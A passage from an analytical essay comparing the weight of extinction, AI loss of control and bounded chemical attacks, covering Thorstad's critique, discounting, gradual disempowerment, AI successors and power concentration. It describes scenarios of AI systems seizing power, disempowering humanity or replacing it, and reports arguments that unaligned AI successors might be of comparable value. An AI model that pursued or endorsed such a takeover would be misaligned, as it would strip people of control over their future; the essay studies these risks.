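A shrinking population also weakens the assumption that a bounded disaster prevents no future lives. Later births would make up for the victims of a chemical attack if humanity always grew back to the size the Earth can support, but not if it declined permanently. If 8 billion people will have 25 billion descendants in all, then killing 8,000 typical people also prevents about 25,000 births. The chemical attack then gets the same weight as extinction, about 4, and the two domains tie again.

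In all these models, existential catastrophe means extinction. Thorstad leaves out permanent disempowerment partly to keep the models simple and partly because, on many views, little of value would remain after it. The weights above therefore don't automatically apply to a takeover that leaves people alive.

### A time of perils

The usual reply to Thorstad is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Sagan suggested that technological civilisations may commonly pass through such a period, and either learn to limit their most dangerous inventions or perish.

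Thorstad extends the simple model to test this. The risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to a lower level for good. Humanity reaches safety with probability (1 − r)^N, so the expected future is large only if N is small and the later risk is very low. With a 20% risk during the perils and 10 billion lives per century, his formula gives these weights:

| Length of the perils | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
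|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 82 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 10 centuries | 19 | 140 | 1,350 |
| 50 centuries | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the perils last 50 centuries, safety afterwards adds almost nothing, because humanity has only a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching it. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day. They should do everything they can to survive if the danger will last only a weekend, but if it will last a year, they are almost certain to die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

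Supporters of the hypothesis therefore need a reason to expect risk to fall steeply and soon. Ord hopes that humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that uniting the world would have a limited effect. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government that cared about everyone would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as the governments of those countries do. Such an increase in concern is far smaller than the hypothesis requires.

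Leopold Aschenbrenner has offered an economic argument for the hypothesis. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry most pessimists come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to spend the optimal amount on safety, but no country has much incentive to pay for protection that benefits everyone else.

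Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural causes account for very little of Ord's estimate of the risk this century. A hostile AI system that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars, and so could a pathogen. In the discussion of *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), Mathers suggested that 60 colonies with plans to expand might bring the risk below 1 in 100,000 per century, since most dangers other than AI threaten a single planet and nothing travels faster than light. That could be right about the distant future, but colonies around other stars are unlikely to exist within the two centuries that the table allows for the perils to end.

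Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant to AI. Advanced AI could end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If so, keeping control of AI would remove one danger and reduce most of the others. An assessor who believed this could put total risk this century at 20% and still give loss of control a weight in the thousands. But they would also have to explain how people would stop such an authority from disempowering everyone else.

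### Growth and averages

The simple model also assumes that every century is worth the same, but later centuries could hold more people, or people with longer and better lives. If the tenth century from now were worth ten times the present one, the hundredth a hundred times, and so on, the weight at a 20% risk would rise from 6 to 26. At a 0.1% risk, it would rise from 1,250 to 1.25 million. Growth therefore raises the weight most for people who are already optimistic about survival.

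Compound growth has a larger effect. If value rose by 25% per century forever, or slightly over 0.2% a year, it would fully offset a 20% risk of extinction per century and make the expected value of the future infinite. Thorstad finds endless compound growth implausible. At 2.1% a year, average income would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries, and well-being does not rise in proportion to wealth anyway. That rate is much faster than needed to offset the risk, but even 25% per century would multiply value by about 10^97 in 100,000 years, and growth would have to stop long before then.

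Uncertainty about the risk also favours a higher weight. Suppose an assessor thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century. The assessor should average the expected number of future lives in the two cases, which gives a weight of about 630 because nearly all those lives are in the lower-risk case. Putting the average risk of about 10% into the formula would give a weight of only 12.

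In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) uses this reasoning to argue that Thorstad's corrections are far too small to undermine the case for reducing extinction risk. Any realistic chance that humanity will become almost perfectly safe dominates the average. For example, a 1% chance that the risk will settle almost at once at 1 in a million per century gives a weight of about 12,500, even if there is a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% permanently.

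The arithmetic is sound, but the weight now depends almost entirely on the 1%, which nobody knows how to estimate. At 0.01%, the weight would fall to about 130. Thorstad points out that if researchers overlooked at least three important factors, there are probably others they still haven't found. Mathers is less sure than Thorstad that a very low future risk is an extreme assumption, but agrees that estimates that are repeatedly wildly wrong eventually no longer deserve trust. Whether a ranking should depend on very small chances of enormous value is a separate question about decision rules.

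### Do the effects last?

Preventing a catastrophe makes a difference to the far future only until something else cancels that difference. Tarsney (2023) models this in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would add 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as the pandemic research in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The model then assumes that people settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the value of civilisation grows quickly. But each year brings some chance of an event, such as a later extinction, that wipes out the difference the money made.

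As Thorstad restates Tarsney's model, preventing catastrophe does more good than the health programmes if the chance of such an event is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks the model assumes settlers spread too fast. If each new colony spent a thousand years filling its planet before sending ships to the next star, five light-years away, humanity would spread at 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold would then fall to about 0.15% per century, and if the risk were at Tarsney's original threshold, the health programmes would do five hundred times more good than preventing catastrophe. Someone who expects a 20% risk in every century would choose the health programmes at either speed.

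Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value, because there is always some probability that people will spread widely and that the effects of present actions will last. But he also finds that, on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of astronomical gains.

### Discounting future lives

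Economists usually give less weight to benefits the later they arrive. One reason is uncertainty, including the risk of extinction. A 20% extinction risk per century works much like a discount rate of 0.22% a year. A more controversial reason is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this view because pain seems no less bad for happening in a later century. Thorstad argues that people who resist giving the far future overwhelming importance may not need pure time preference, because a high continuing risk of extinction has a similar effect.

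Pure time preference limits the weight even if humanity is sure to last forever. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials who appraise public spending, sets it at 0.5% a year. At that rate, a life a thousand years from now counts for less than 1% of a life today, and a permanent flow of 100 million lives a year counts for as much as 20 billion lives today. That gives extinction a weight of 3.5. The guidance applies a total rate of 1.5% to effects on life and health for the first 30 years. If that rate continued forever, the weight would be 1.8. Loss of control would still rank first, though by less than a factor of two.

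Officials must also test projects lasting more than 50 years without pure time preference. The Treasury adopted this rule after the economist Nicholas Stern concluded that pure time preference was ethically indefensible for decisions that permanently transfer wealth from the future to the present.

The guidance also includes 1% a year for "catastrophic risk". This covers disruptions such as natural disasters, plus a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with the economy. It is not an official estimate of extinction risk, though it is easy to mistake for one. Read that way, it would give humanity a 63% chance of dying out within a century, and the weight would be about 2.2. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) found that the figure combined unspecified amounts of existential risk, individual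 mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete. They recommended keeping 1% but justifying it purely as a premium for economic risk.

Freeman and Groom's approach would favour protection against disasters. For projects that pay off most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend replacing the 1% with −0.5%, for a total rate of 1.5% over the first 30 years. Safeguards against loss of control of AI could plausibly count as such projects. Freeman and Groom also suggest that officials could assume the value of health rises by about 2% a year. With both changes, a life saved by such a project in 30 years would count for about 16% more than a life saved today. Beyond 125 years, they recommend a full analysis of welfare instead of a standard discount rate.

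The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government has cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, fully accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations, and partly accepted five.

### If the future would be bad

Every weight above 1 in this section assumes that future lives would be good on balance. If they would be bad, a longer future makes F more negative. Suppose the average future life is so bad that preventing it does a hundredth as much good as preventing a death. At a 20% risk per century, F is −400 million and the weight falls slightly below 1. At a 1% risk, F is −9.9 billion, which outweighs the 8 billion deaths, so extinction counts as an improvement.

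There are several reasons to fear such a future. People already raise billions of animals in terrible conditions, and they might take that industry to other planets, or take ecosystems full of hungry and diseased wild animals. They might build conscious software and put it to work without noticing that it suffers. Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst agony, and would refuse a week of extreme torture even if endless bliss followed. A very long future would almost certainly contain suffering that bad.

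Optimists reply that many people want to create happy lives and hardly anyone wants to create misery for its own sake, so the very best futures are more likely than the very worst. This argument is reasonable for what people would do deliberately, but weaker for suffering that nobody intends, such as the suffering in factory farms, which grew out of a demand for cheap meat. The size of the harm also matters. If a bad future would be nine times as bad as a good future would be good, a 10% chance of the bad one is enough to cancel a 90% chance of the good one.

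F also depends on what comes after humanity, because it is the difference between a future with people and whatever replaces it. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would leave other animals alive. Loss of control could leave AI systems that spread through space. If those systems had experiences, wonderful ones would make F smaller than the table suggests, and dreadful ones would make it larger. Two extinctions with the same death toll could therefore deserve different weights.

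Doubts about whether the future will be good are a poor reason to be relaxed about extinction. Survivors who found they were creating misery could change course, or even stop having children, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Uncertainty about whether F is positive or negative does reduce extinction's weight. If an assessor puts the chance of a good future at 60% and of an equally bad one at 40%, the expected value is only a fifth of F. At a 1% risk per century, this lowers extinction's weight from 125 to about 26.

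## Is permanent disempowerment as bad as extinction?

The stipulated example assumes that losing control of AI kills everyone, but AI systems could take power and leave people alive. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), an essay about people who give priority to the very long-term future, the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance that humanity would outlast this century after an AI takeover at 80% or more. He reasoned that present civilisation uses only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so people would survive if even a few AI systems had a slight wish to preserve them, whether from nostalgia, scientific curiosity or an old promise. One commenter mostly agreed but expected a takeover to kill either under 5% of people or over 95%, while another found the arguments for expecting extinction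 compelling.

Suppose nobody dies in 80% of takeovers and everybody dies in the rest. Expected deaths from loss of control then fall from 800 a year to 160, one fifth of the chemical attack's toll, so anyone who counts only deaths would rank the chemical attack first. To put loss of control back in first place, an assessor has to say how much of the future loss, F, occurs when people survive without power. The table gives the yearly loss from loss of control if the 1 in 10 million outcome is always disempowerment without deaths. The yearly loss from the chemical attack stays at 800.

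| Share of the future lost | F = 8 billion | F = 72 billion | F = 990 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | 7,200 | 99,000 |
| 50% | 400 | 3,600 | 49,500 |
| 10% | 80 | 720 | 9,900 |

Disempowerment outranks the chemical attack when it destroys future value worth more than 8 billion deaths. That threshold is 11% of F if F is 72 billion, and less than 1% if F is 990 billion, the figure for an extinction risk of 1% per century. With F at 72 billion and MacAskill's 80% survival rate, the combined loss from both kinds of takeover is 7,360 if disempowerment destroys all future value and 2,176 if it destroys a tenth. Loss of control ranks first in both cases, but most of the lower figure comes from the one takeover in five that kills everyone.

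### Comfortable but powerless

AI systems that governed well might leave people healthier and richer than they are now. If well-being is all that matters and F consists of lives on Earth, the share lost could be close to zero, because people would still live those lives.

It would be much higher if F included the settlement of space. The estimate of 10^36 lives in a settled Milky Way is 10^20 times Bostrom's conservative figure for the Earth, so people confined to this planet would miss almost all of that future. Keeping humans alive would take few resources, which makes survival more likely but also means that the survivors could end up with a tiny part of what humanity might have had.

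Someone who values self-government for its own sake would consider disempowerment a large loss even on Earth. On a person-affecting view, that loss is limited mainly to what people now alive would lose. If losing all influence over the future were a tenth as bad as dying, the loss to 8 billion people would equal 800 million deaths, or 80 expected deaths a year in the example, and the chemical attack would rank higher.

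MacAskill expects that people would feel fairly content with their disempowerment in most cases. Their contentment would be weak evidence that they had lost little, because AI systems that produced most books, films and conversation would also influence what people wanted.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked.

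Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they can't function without people. Workers receive about 60% of national income in the United States, and their spending guides what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them.

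AI could remove the need for human participation. A company that insisted on human approval for each decision would lose business to faster competitors, and a country that kept human officers and analysts might fall behind its rivals. As wages shrank, governments would rely on taxing AI profits and would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. Automated police would also obey orders to fire on a crowd that human officers might refuse.

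Kulveit and colleagues expect that using one institution to repair another would move the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone who lost their job, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If the state also protected them from manipulative AI-made culture, it would gain power over what they could read and say.

In "relative" disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may live better than before, while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards ends unrelated to human needs. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. In "absolute" disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, which could end in extinction. Disempowerment could therefore fit any row of the table, with a death toll anywhere from zero to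 the entire population.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this account only makes things worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, and societies have often redirected technologies that seemed unstoppable. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated resistance but expect competition to eliminate those who resist. History supports Jedlička up to a point. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies worked because the people in charge needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI would remove that need. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while people still had something to withhold.

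In the formula, effective resistance lowers the probability p but doesn't change the share of F. It could also raise the death toll. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology itself does much damage.

A ranking can also omit gradual disempowerment because of how assessors divide risks into domains. Kulveit and colleagues don't label their scenario "loss of control", although *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats it as much the same idea. Testing a single model would reveal little, since each system might behave well. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking society instead, for example by measuring AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems.

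### Power in the hands of a few

AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could still disempower nearly everyone, if the owners were a small group that used it to take over. The owners would be able to direct the systems and shut them down, so this isn't loss of control as defined here, and an assessor who examined only loss of control would miss it.

Dictators have always needed other people to enforce their orders, and they have always died. Automated armies and surveillance could replace the enforcers, and Hutchinson notes that advanced AI might keep a ruler in power indefinitely by extending the ruler's life or copying the ruler's mind into a computer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's research, adds that AI systems could also enforce institutions indefinitely.

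How much of F would disappear depends on the rulers. They would probably want other people around, which makes mass death less likely than under an indifferent AI. They might share out great wealth and leave people free in private life, or they might be cruel in ways that an indifferent machine would have no reason to be. A commenter on Hutchinson's essay argued that concentrated power would also raise the chance of a later AI takeover, because rulers who relied on AI to stay in power would keep handing it more authority.

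### AI successors

If AI systems killed everyone and then built a civilisation of their own, the universe would not be empty afterwards. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where "unaligned" describes systems that don't share human preferences, Matthew Barnett contrasts this with an asteroid that ended humanity and left nothing in its place. The total view counts well-being whoever has it, so its supporters can't assume that replacement by AI would destroy the future's value. They also have to assume that the successors' future would be worth much less than ours.

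F is the difference in value between the two futures. If humanity's future is worth 72 billion, successors that achieved a quarter of that value would reduce F to 54 billion and extinction's weight from 10 to 7.75. Successors that did equally well would reduce F to zero, and extinction would again tie with the chemical attack. If they did 12% better, the gain would outweigh 8 billion deaths. Few people would accept that result, which is a reason to doubt that morality is only a matter of adding up well-being.

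Barnett concludes that, on the total view, making AI share human preferences could be roughly neutral in value. He still thinks extinction by AI would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die.

One reply is that the successors might feel nothing, in which case a galaxy full of them would be worth no more than an empty one. Barnett points out that octopuses and humans seem to have evolved consciousness separately, since their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If consciousness has arisen more than once, it may tend to develop in any sophisticated mind. But octopuses and humans are both animals with bodies and nervous systems, and AI developers build minds in a very different way. One commenter on Barnett's post noted that, on an influential view of intelligence, a mind doesn't need joy or curiosity to be good at reaching its goals,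 so a very capable AI could lack both.

The successors might also be conscious but care about nothing worthwhile. Barnett quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks people are too quick to picture AI systems as children, and that it would be just as accurate to picture a corporation such as PepsiCo maximising its profits across the universe. Barnett answers that AI systems learn from human writing and will probably absorb many human ideas about what matters, though he accepts that a system can understand those ideas without sharing them.

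His stronger point is that people rarely create conscious beings for the beings' own sake. They spend most of their money on themselves and their families, and they breed vast numbers of animals to eat. A supporter of the total view has to compare the successors with what people would really do, which may fall far short of the best they could do.

These questions are unsettled, but an assessor can still quantify the uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance that the successors are conscious, and their future would be half as good as ours if they are, the expected value is a quarter of humanity's future, which is the case with a weight of 7.75. The successor objection therefore lowers the weight only modestly unless the assessor is fairly confident that AI would do well.

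There is also the practical reply that people who keep control can study the question and hand over power later if AI turns out to deserve it, whereas a takeover would end the discussion. Barnett doesn't accept that waiting is neutral, because the present generation would die of old age in the meantime and other humans would replace it. He sees no reason to assume that their values would be better than an AI's. This is a fair point about the harm of delay, but it does less to justify a choice that nobody could reverse. An AI system, like a person, might also deserve kind treatment and still be a poor choice to run the world.

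Someone who rejects the total view can object more simply to replacing humanity. *Eigenism* (2026) proposes an ethics for humans and AI in which well-being carries moral weight through its connection to beings that already exist. On this view, replacing humanity with a vast number of unrelated minds would be a great loss, however happy those minds were. Barnett regards special concern for the human species as a prejudice, like other favouritism based on group membership, but a person can want their language or family to continue without thinking other languages or families are worth less.

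Forethought has published a more optimistic case for handing the future to AI systems that pursue the good. The case covers only systems that people deliberately choose, not accidental takeovers. Since the future will probably go quite badly by default, a handover would only have to improve on that. One suggested compromise would let present human values govern nearby space, while distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible by whatever standard turned out to be correct.

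### Outcomes worse than extinction

The share of F lost can exceed 100%, because a future can be worse than nothing. Animals evolved pain because it guides behaviour effectively, and an AI system that was indifferent to suffering might build workers that suffered if that made them more useful. A commenter on Barnett's post thought intelligent machines would have little use for pain but might well be driven by fear and stress.

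Suppose an AI takeover kills nobody but leads to a future as bad as humanity's would have been good. It destroys 72 billion units of value and adds 72 billion units of harm, so the yearly loss is 14,400, compared with 8,000 for extinction that leaves nothing behind. On these figures, disempowerment is worse than extinction once it causes a loss of more than 111% of the future's value. That could happen even if people lived comfortably, as long as enough other minds suffered.

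### What other life might do

A pandemic that killed every human would leave most other species unharmed. MacAskill thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve in the time the Earth has left. Chimpanzees would have a head start, since their line separated from ours only a few million years ago. An asteroid large enough to kill every big land animal would set evolution back much further. A hostile AI might prevent another intelligent species from ever evolving, since that species could one day build a competing system.

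If a pandemic and an AI takeover each had a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing everyone, their yearly losses would depend on what came afterwards. With an even chance that a new species would later do as well as humanity, F for the pandemic would be 36 billion and its yearly loss would be 4,400. The AI takeover's yearly loss would be 8,000 if the AI left nothing of value, but also 4,400 if the AI's own civilisation were worth half of ours. The adjustments for a new species and for an AI civilisation are both guesses, and they could cancel out.

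The hope of a new species also depends on how much we value the distant future. Evolution might need tens of millions of years to produce one, and at the British Treasury's 0.5% rate of pure time preference, a civilisation that far away counts for almost nothing. The survival of animals is not clearly a comfort either. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that if wild animals suffer more than they flourish, and only humans could ever help them, a human extinction that spares nature is worse for that reason.

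*Existential risks are not just about humanity* argues that an event could destroy humanity's whole potential and still not be overwhelmingly bad, if someone else would make good use of our part of the universe.

### From extinction to concentrated power

Hutchinson observed in May 2026 that many longtermists had moved from preventing extinction towards preventing extreme concentrations of power. She suggested several causes. AI systems have turned out to understand human wishes better than many people expected, so a completely alien AI that wipes everyone out seems less likely. Progress has been fast but steady, which gives ambitious people time to plan a seizure of power but leaves governments too little time to stop them. She also thought American checks on power had weakened. But she suspected that part of the change was social, since a much broader coalition can worry about concentrated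 power.

In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill argued that a surviving humanity would probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could. His *Supplement* (2026) calculates the future's expected value by multiplying the chance that we survive this century by the expected value of the future if we do. If the chance is 80% and the value is 10% of the best possible, the future is worth 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, but making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%.

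These figures show how much room there is for improvement, but not how much of it anyone could achieve. They also matter for F, because if people would have made poor use of the future, disempowerment takes away only what they would have done with it, which may be a tenth of their potential.

In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated a chance of under 1% that some event before 2100 stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a chance of over 50% that an event meaningfully changes the value of that life's future, and a somewhat lower chance if the change has to be predictable. He argued that AI that disempowered humanity would still spread to the stars, so AI safety is about who guides the future. He also estimated that work on AI safety gets 10 to 100 times the resources of work on concentrated power. In February 2026, he surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential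 security. They ranked concentrated power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth, though he warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

Definitions account for some of the disagreement. During a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organisers asked whether it was better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. They defined "we" as intelligent life from Earth, so if an AI killed every human, that would not count as extinction. In the *Discussion Thread*, one voter ignored the definition because it changed the ordinary meaning of the question. An organiser then suggested counting a takeover as extinction if the AI had no moral value, and another participant objected that this would build a moral judgement into the question.

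Hutchinson doubts the change mainly because most attempts to influence the distant future fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. MacAskill addresses this view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* and argues that events other than extinction could have lasting effects in our lifetimes and beyond. He lists permanent institutions, immortal rulers, the settlement of space and the design of new kinds of beings. He isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

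Ben Millwood, another commenter on Hutchinson's essay, argued that preventing an extinction has permanent effects only if the time of perils then ends. People who expect it to end usually cite space settlement as the reason, and distant settlements could preserve a political system as well as a species. Hutchinson thought she might have focused too much on extinction in the past.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that any regime would last forever, because even one that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. A billion years is close enough to forever for ranking risks, so the chance that a regime falls within a few centuries matters much more.

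The table is for a regime that has a 1 in 10 million chance of taking over each year, kills nobody, and removes all value from human life while it lasts. The risk of extinction is again 1% per century, so F is 990 billion.

| Chance per century that the regime falls | Expected centuries under the regime | Share of the future lost | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 50% | 49,000 |
| 10% | 8 | 8% | 8,200 |
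| 50% | 1 | 1% | 980 |

A regime as fragile as most past dictatorships would barely outrank the chemical attack, and would rank below it if life under the regime kept even a fifth of its value. A regime that AI made ten or fifty times more durable would rank far above the attack. An assessor comparing these domains would therefore learn more from studying how such regimes might end than from refining the estimate of F.

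## Could chemical, radiological and other bounded attacks also lead to an existential catastrophe?

The stipulated example sets the chemical attack's future loss, F, at zero because humanity recovers from it. That is reasonable if we count only the direct harm from the poisoning, but less clearly so if we include what armies, governments and frightened voters might do next.

### Why some weapons have limited reach

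A toxic chemical or radioactive substance can't reproduce and thins out as it spreads, so an attacker who wants to poison twice as many people needs roughly twice as much of it. Poisoning a continent would take industrial-scale production, which would be hard to hide. But a contagious pathogen multiplies in every person it infects. If each patient infects two others, and nobody is immune or changes their behaviour, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the 20th round of infection, and the count would exceed the world's population by the 33rd.

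Some biological attacks are bounded too. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the quantity released limits the harm much as it does in a chemical attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, count 17 infections and five deaths from the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

| Event | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Gas attacks in the First World War | About 90,000 over the whole war |
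| Chemical attack on Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 |
| Nerve gas attack on Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Estimates from about 300 to 1,700 |
| Nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, 1995 | 14 |
| Gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, 1984 | Several thousand within days, perhaps 15,000 or more in all |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | About 30 within months, and a projected 4,000 at most among the people most exposed |
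| Stolen medical radiation source in Goiânia, Brazil, 1987 | 4 |
| Influenza pandemic of 1918 | More than 50 million |

The radiological entries are accidents because no attacker has yet set off a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The hypothetical chemical attack would kill 8,000 people, more than any single attack in the table.

Nazi Germany is the one terrible exception to the chemical record. It murdered about 2.7 million Jews in its killing centres, most of them with gas. The victims were prisoners, and a state ran the killing for years. The physical limits on chemical weapons would therefore offer much less protection against a regime or an AI system that already controlled its victims than against an attacker that didn't.

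Experts on global disasters mostly leave these weapons out of their assessments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* says that its 2022 tournament didn't ask about dirty bombs or reactor accidents because the experts it consulted found no plausible way for them to cause a global catastrophe. RAND (2024) assessed six hazards for the US government: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The absence of chemical and radiological attacks from that list is only weak evidence that they couldn't cause such a catastrophe, since they may never have been considered, but it is consistent with the casualty record.

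### How small the chance of escalation has to be

Let q be the chance that a chemical attack leads, by any route, to an existential catastrophe. If F is 72 billion, extinction costs 80 billion in all, and the chemical attack's yearly loss becomes:

**loss = p × (D + q × 80 billion)**

| Chance that an attack ends in extinction (q) | Yearly loss from chemical attacks | Yearly loss from loss of control |
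|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 880 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,800 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,800 | 8,000 |

The two domains tie when q is about 1 in 1.1 million, and a larger future barely changes that threshold. An attack that happens once a decade and ends humanity one time in a million is exactly as likely to end it as the stipulated loss of control, so the value of the future counts equally in both domains.

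### War, institutions and collapse

The most obvious way a bounded attack could lead to an existential catastrophe is by starting a war. The assassin who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 killed two people, and the war that followed killed millions. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls great-power war an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the total risk of existential catastrophe even if it would seldom be one itself. He guessed that ruling out great-power war this century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total at one in six, that is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1% chance he gives nuclear war of directly causing an existential catastrophe.

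Suppose one chemical attack in a thousand set off a nuclear war that killed 800 million people, and one such war in fifty ended in extinction. Then q is 1 in 50,000. The wars would add about 80,000 expected deaths a year to the direct toll of 800. The chemical domain would therefore rank first in the stipulated example, even for someone who gave the future no weight.

Nobody has good evidence for the one-in-a-thousand figure. For events that had never happened, some forecasters in the 2022 tournament used the "rule of three", under which something that has not happened in n trials probably has a chance below 3/n per trial. Thirty serious chemical attacks without a great-power war would show only that the chance of such an attack leading to one is probably below one in ten. An assessor should also leave out wars that would have started anyway, because rivals on the brink of war can find another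 pretext.

Attacks can also make the world safer. After the Ghouta attack, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's declared chemical weapons. In a May and June 2026 survey covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. q should therefore reflect an attack's net effect.

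A bounded attack might also do lasting damage without causing extinction. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that people who care about the far future should not think only about extinction, because smaller events may change the direction civilisation takes, which he calls trajectory changes. A disaster could interrupt a long run of growth and cooperation, or bring people with worse values to power. If F is 72 billion, a permanent 1% reduction in the future's value is as bad as 720 million deaths. If each chemical attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such a reduction, that would add 720 to the yearly loss of 800.

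That sum depends on the change being permanent, and most political changes fade. The 2026 survey does suggest that institutions could be fragile. The typical expert thought there was about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight large democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. But the survey didn't cover how much a terrorist attack would add to that chance, which is what an assessor needs to know.

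Disasters may also combine. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, describes how a breakdown in power and food supplies could quickly make cities uninhabitable, and how a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. He still regards extinction as "a very high bar, even for multiple of these threats in combination".

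### Would civilisation recover?

Humanity could probably recover even if very few people survived. Michael Vermeer, who led a RAND study of extinction, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people might be enough for the species to recover, and that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 alive.

Whether survivors would rebuild an advanced civilisation is harder to judge. The Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's people, but its cities, churches and universities carried on, and the population eventually recovered. The epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas were worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that they killed 90% of the indigenous population, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie give a figure of 98% for one people, the Western Abenaki. Many of these peoples survived but lost their land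 and independence to the colonists. After a global disaster, there would be no outsiders to conquer the survivors or help them.

MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that recovery is likely even after enormous losses, because survivors would inherit domesticated crops, tools and libraries. One of his main worries is that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal, which could make a second industrial revolution harder. These arguments rely on analogy, because no industrial civilisation has ever collapsed worldwide.

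For the largest disasters, even a modest chance that the survivors never rebuild matters. In Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, a 10% chance of this would add 7.2 billion to a death toll of 7.92 billion, if F is 72 billion. It matters much less for a chemical attack, which would leave 99.9999% of humanity alive and nearly all its infrastructure standing. Such an attack could prevent recovery only if it first caused a far bigger disaster.

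### Which dangers could kill everyone?

ÓhÉigeartaigh found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. He considers engineered pathogens more worrying because advances in biology are putting dangerous capabilities within reach of small groups. His scenarios include a fast pandemic that stops people from running the food, water and power systems, and a disease with a long incubation period that reaches most people before anyone notices it. He also reports that leading biologists have warned about "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms that might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

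He cites one estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Other modellers expect much less smoke. Either way, he thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction by itself. He regards losing control of a highly capable AI system as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, although many researchers think it very unlikely.

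His review has no section on chemical or radiological attacks. It mentions nerve gas attacks by Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, but describes them as local. It also covers chemical pollution that may reduce fertility, but he says it would be premature to treat this as an extinction threat.

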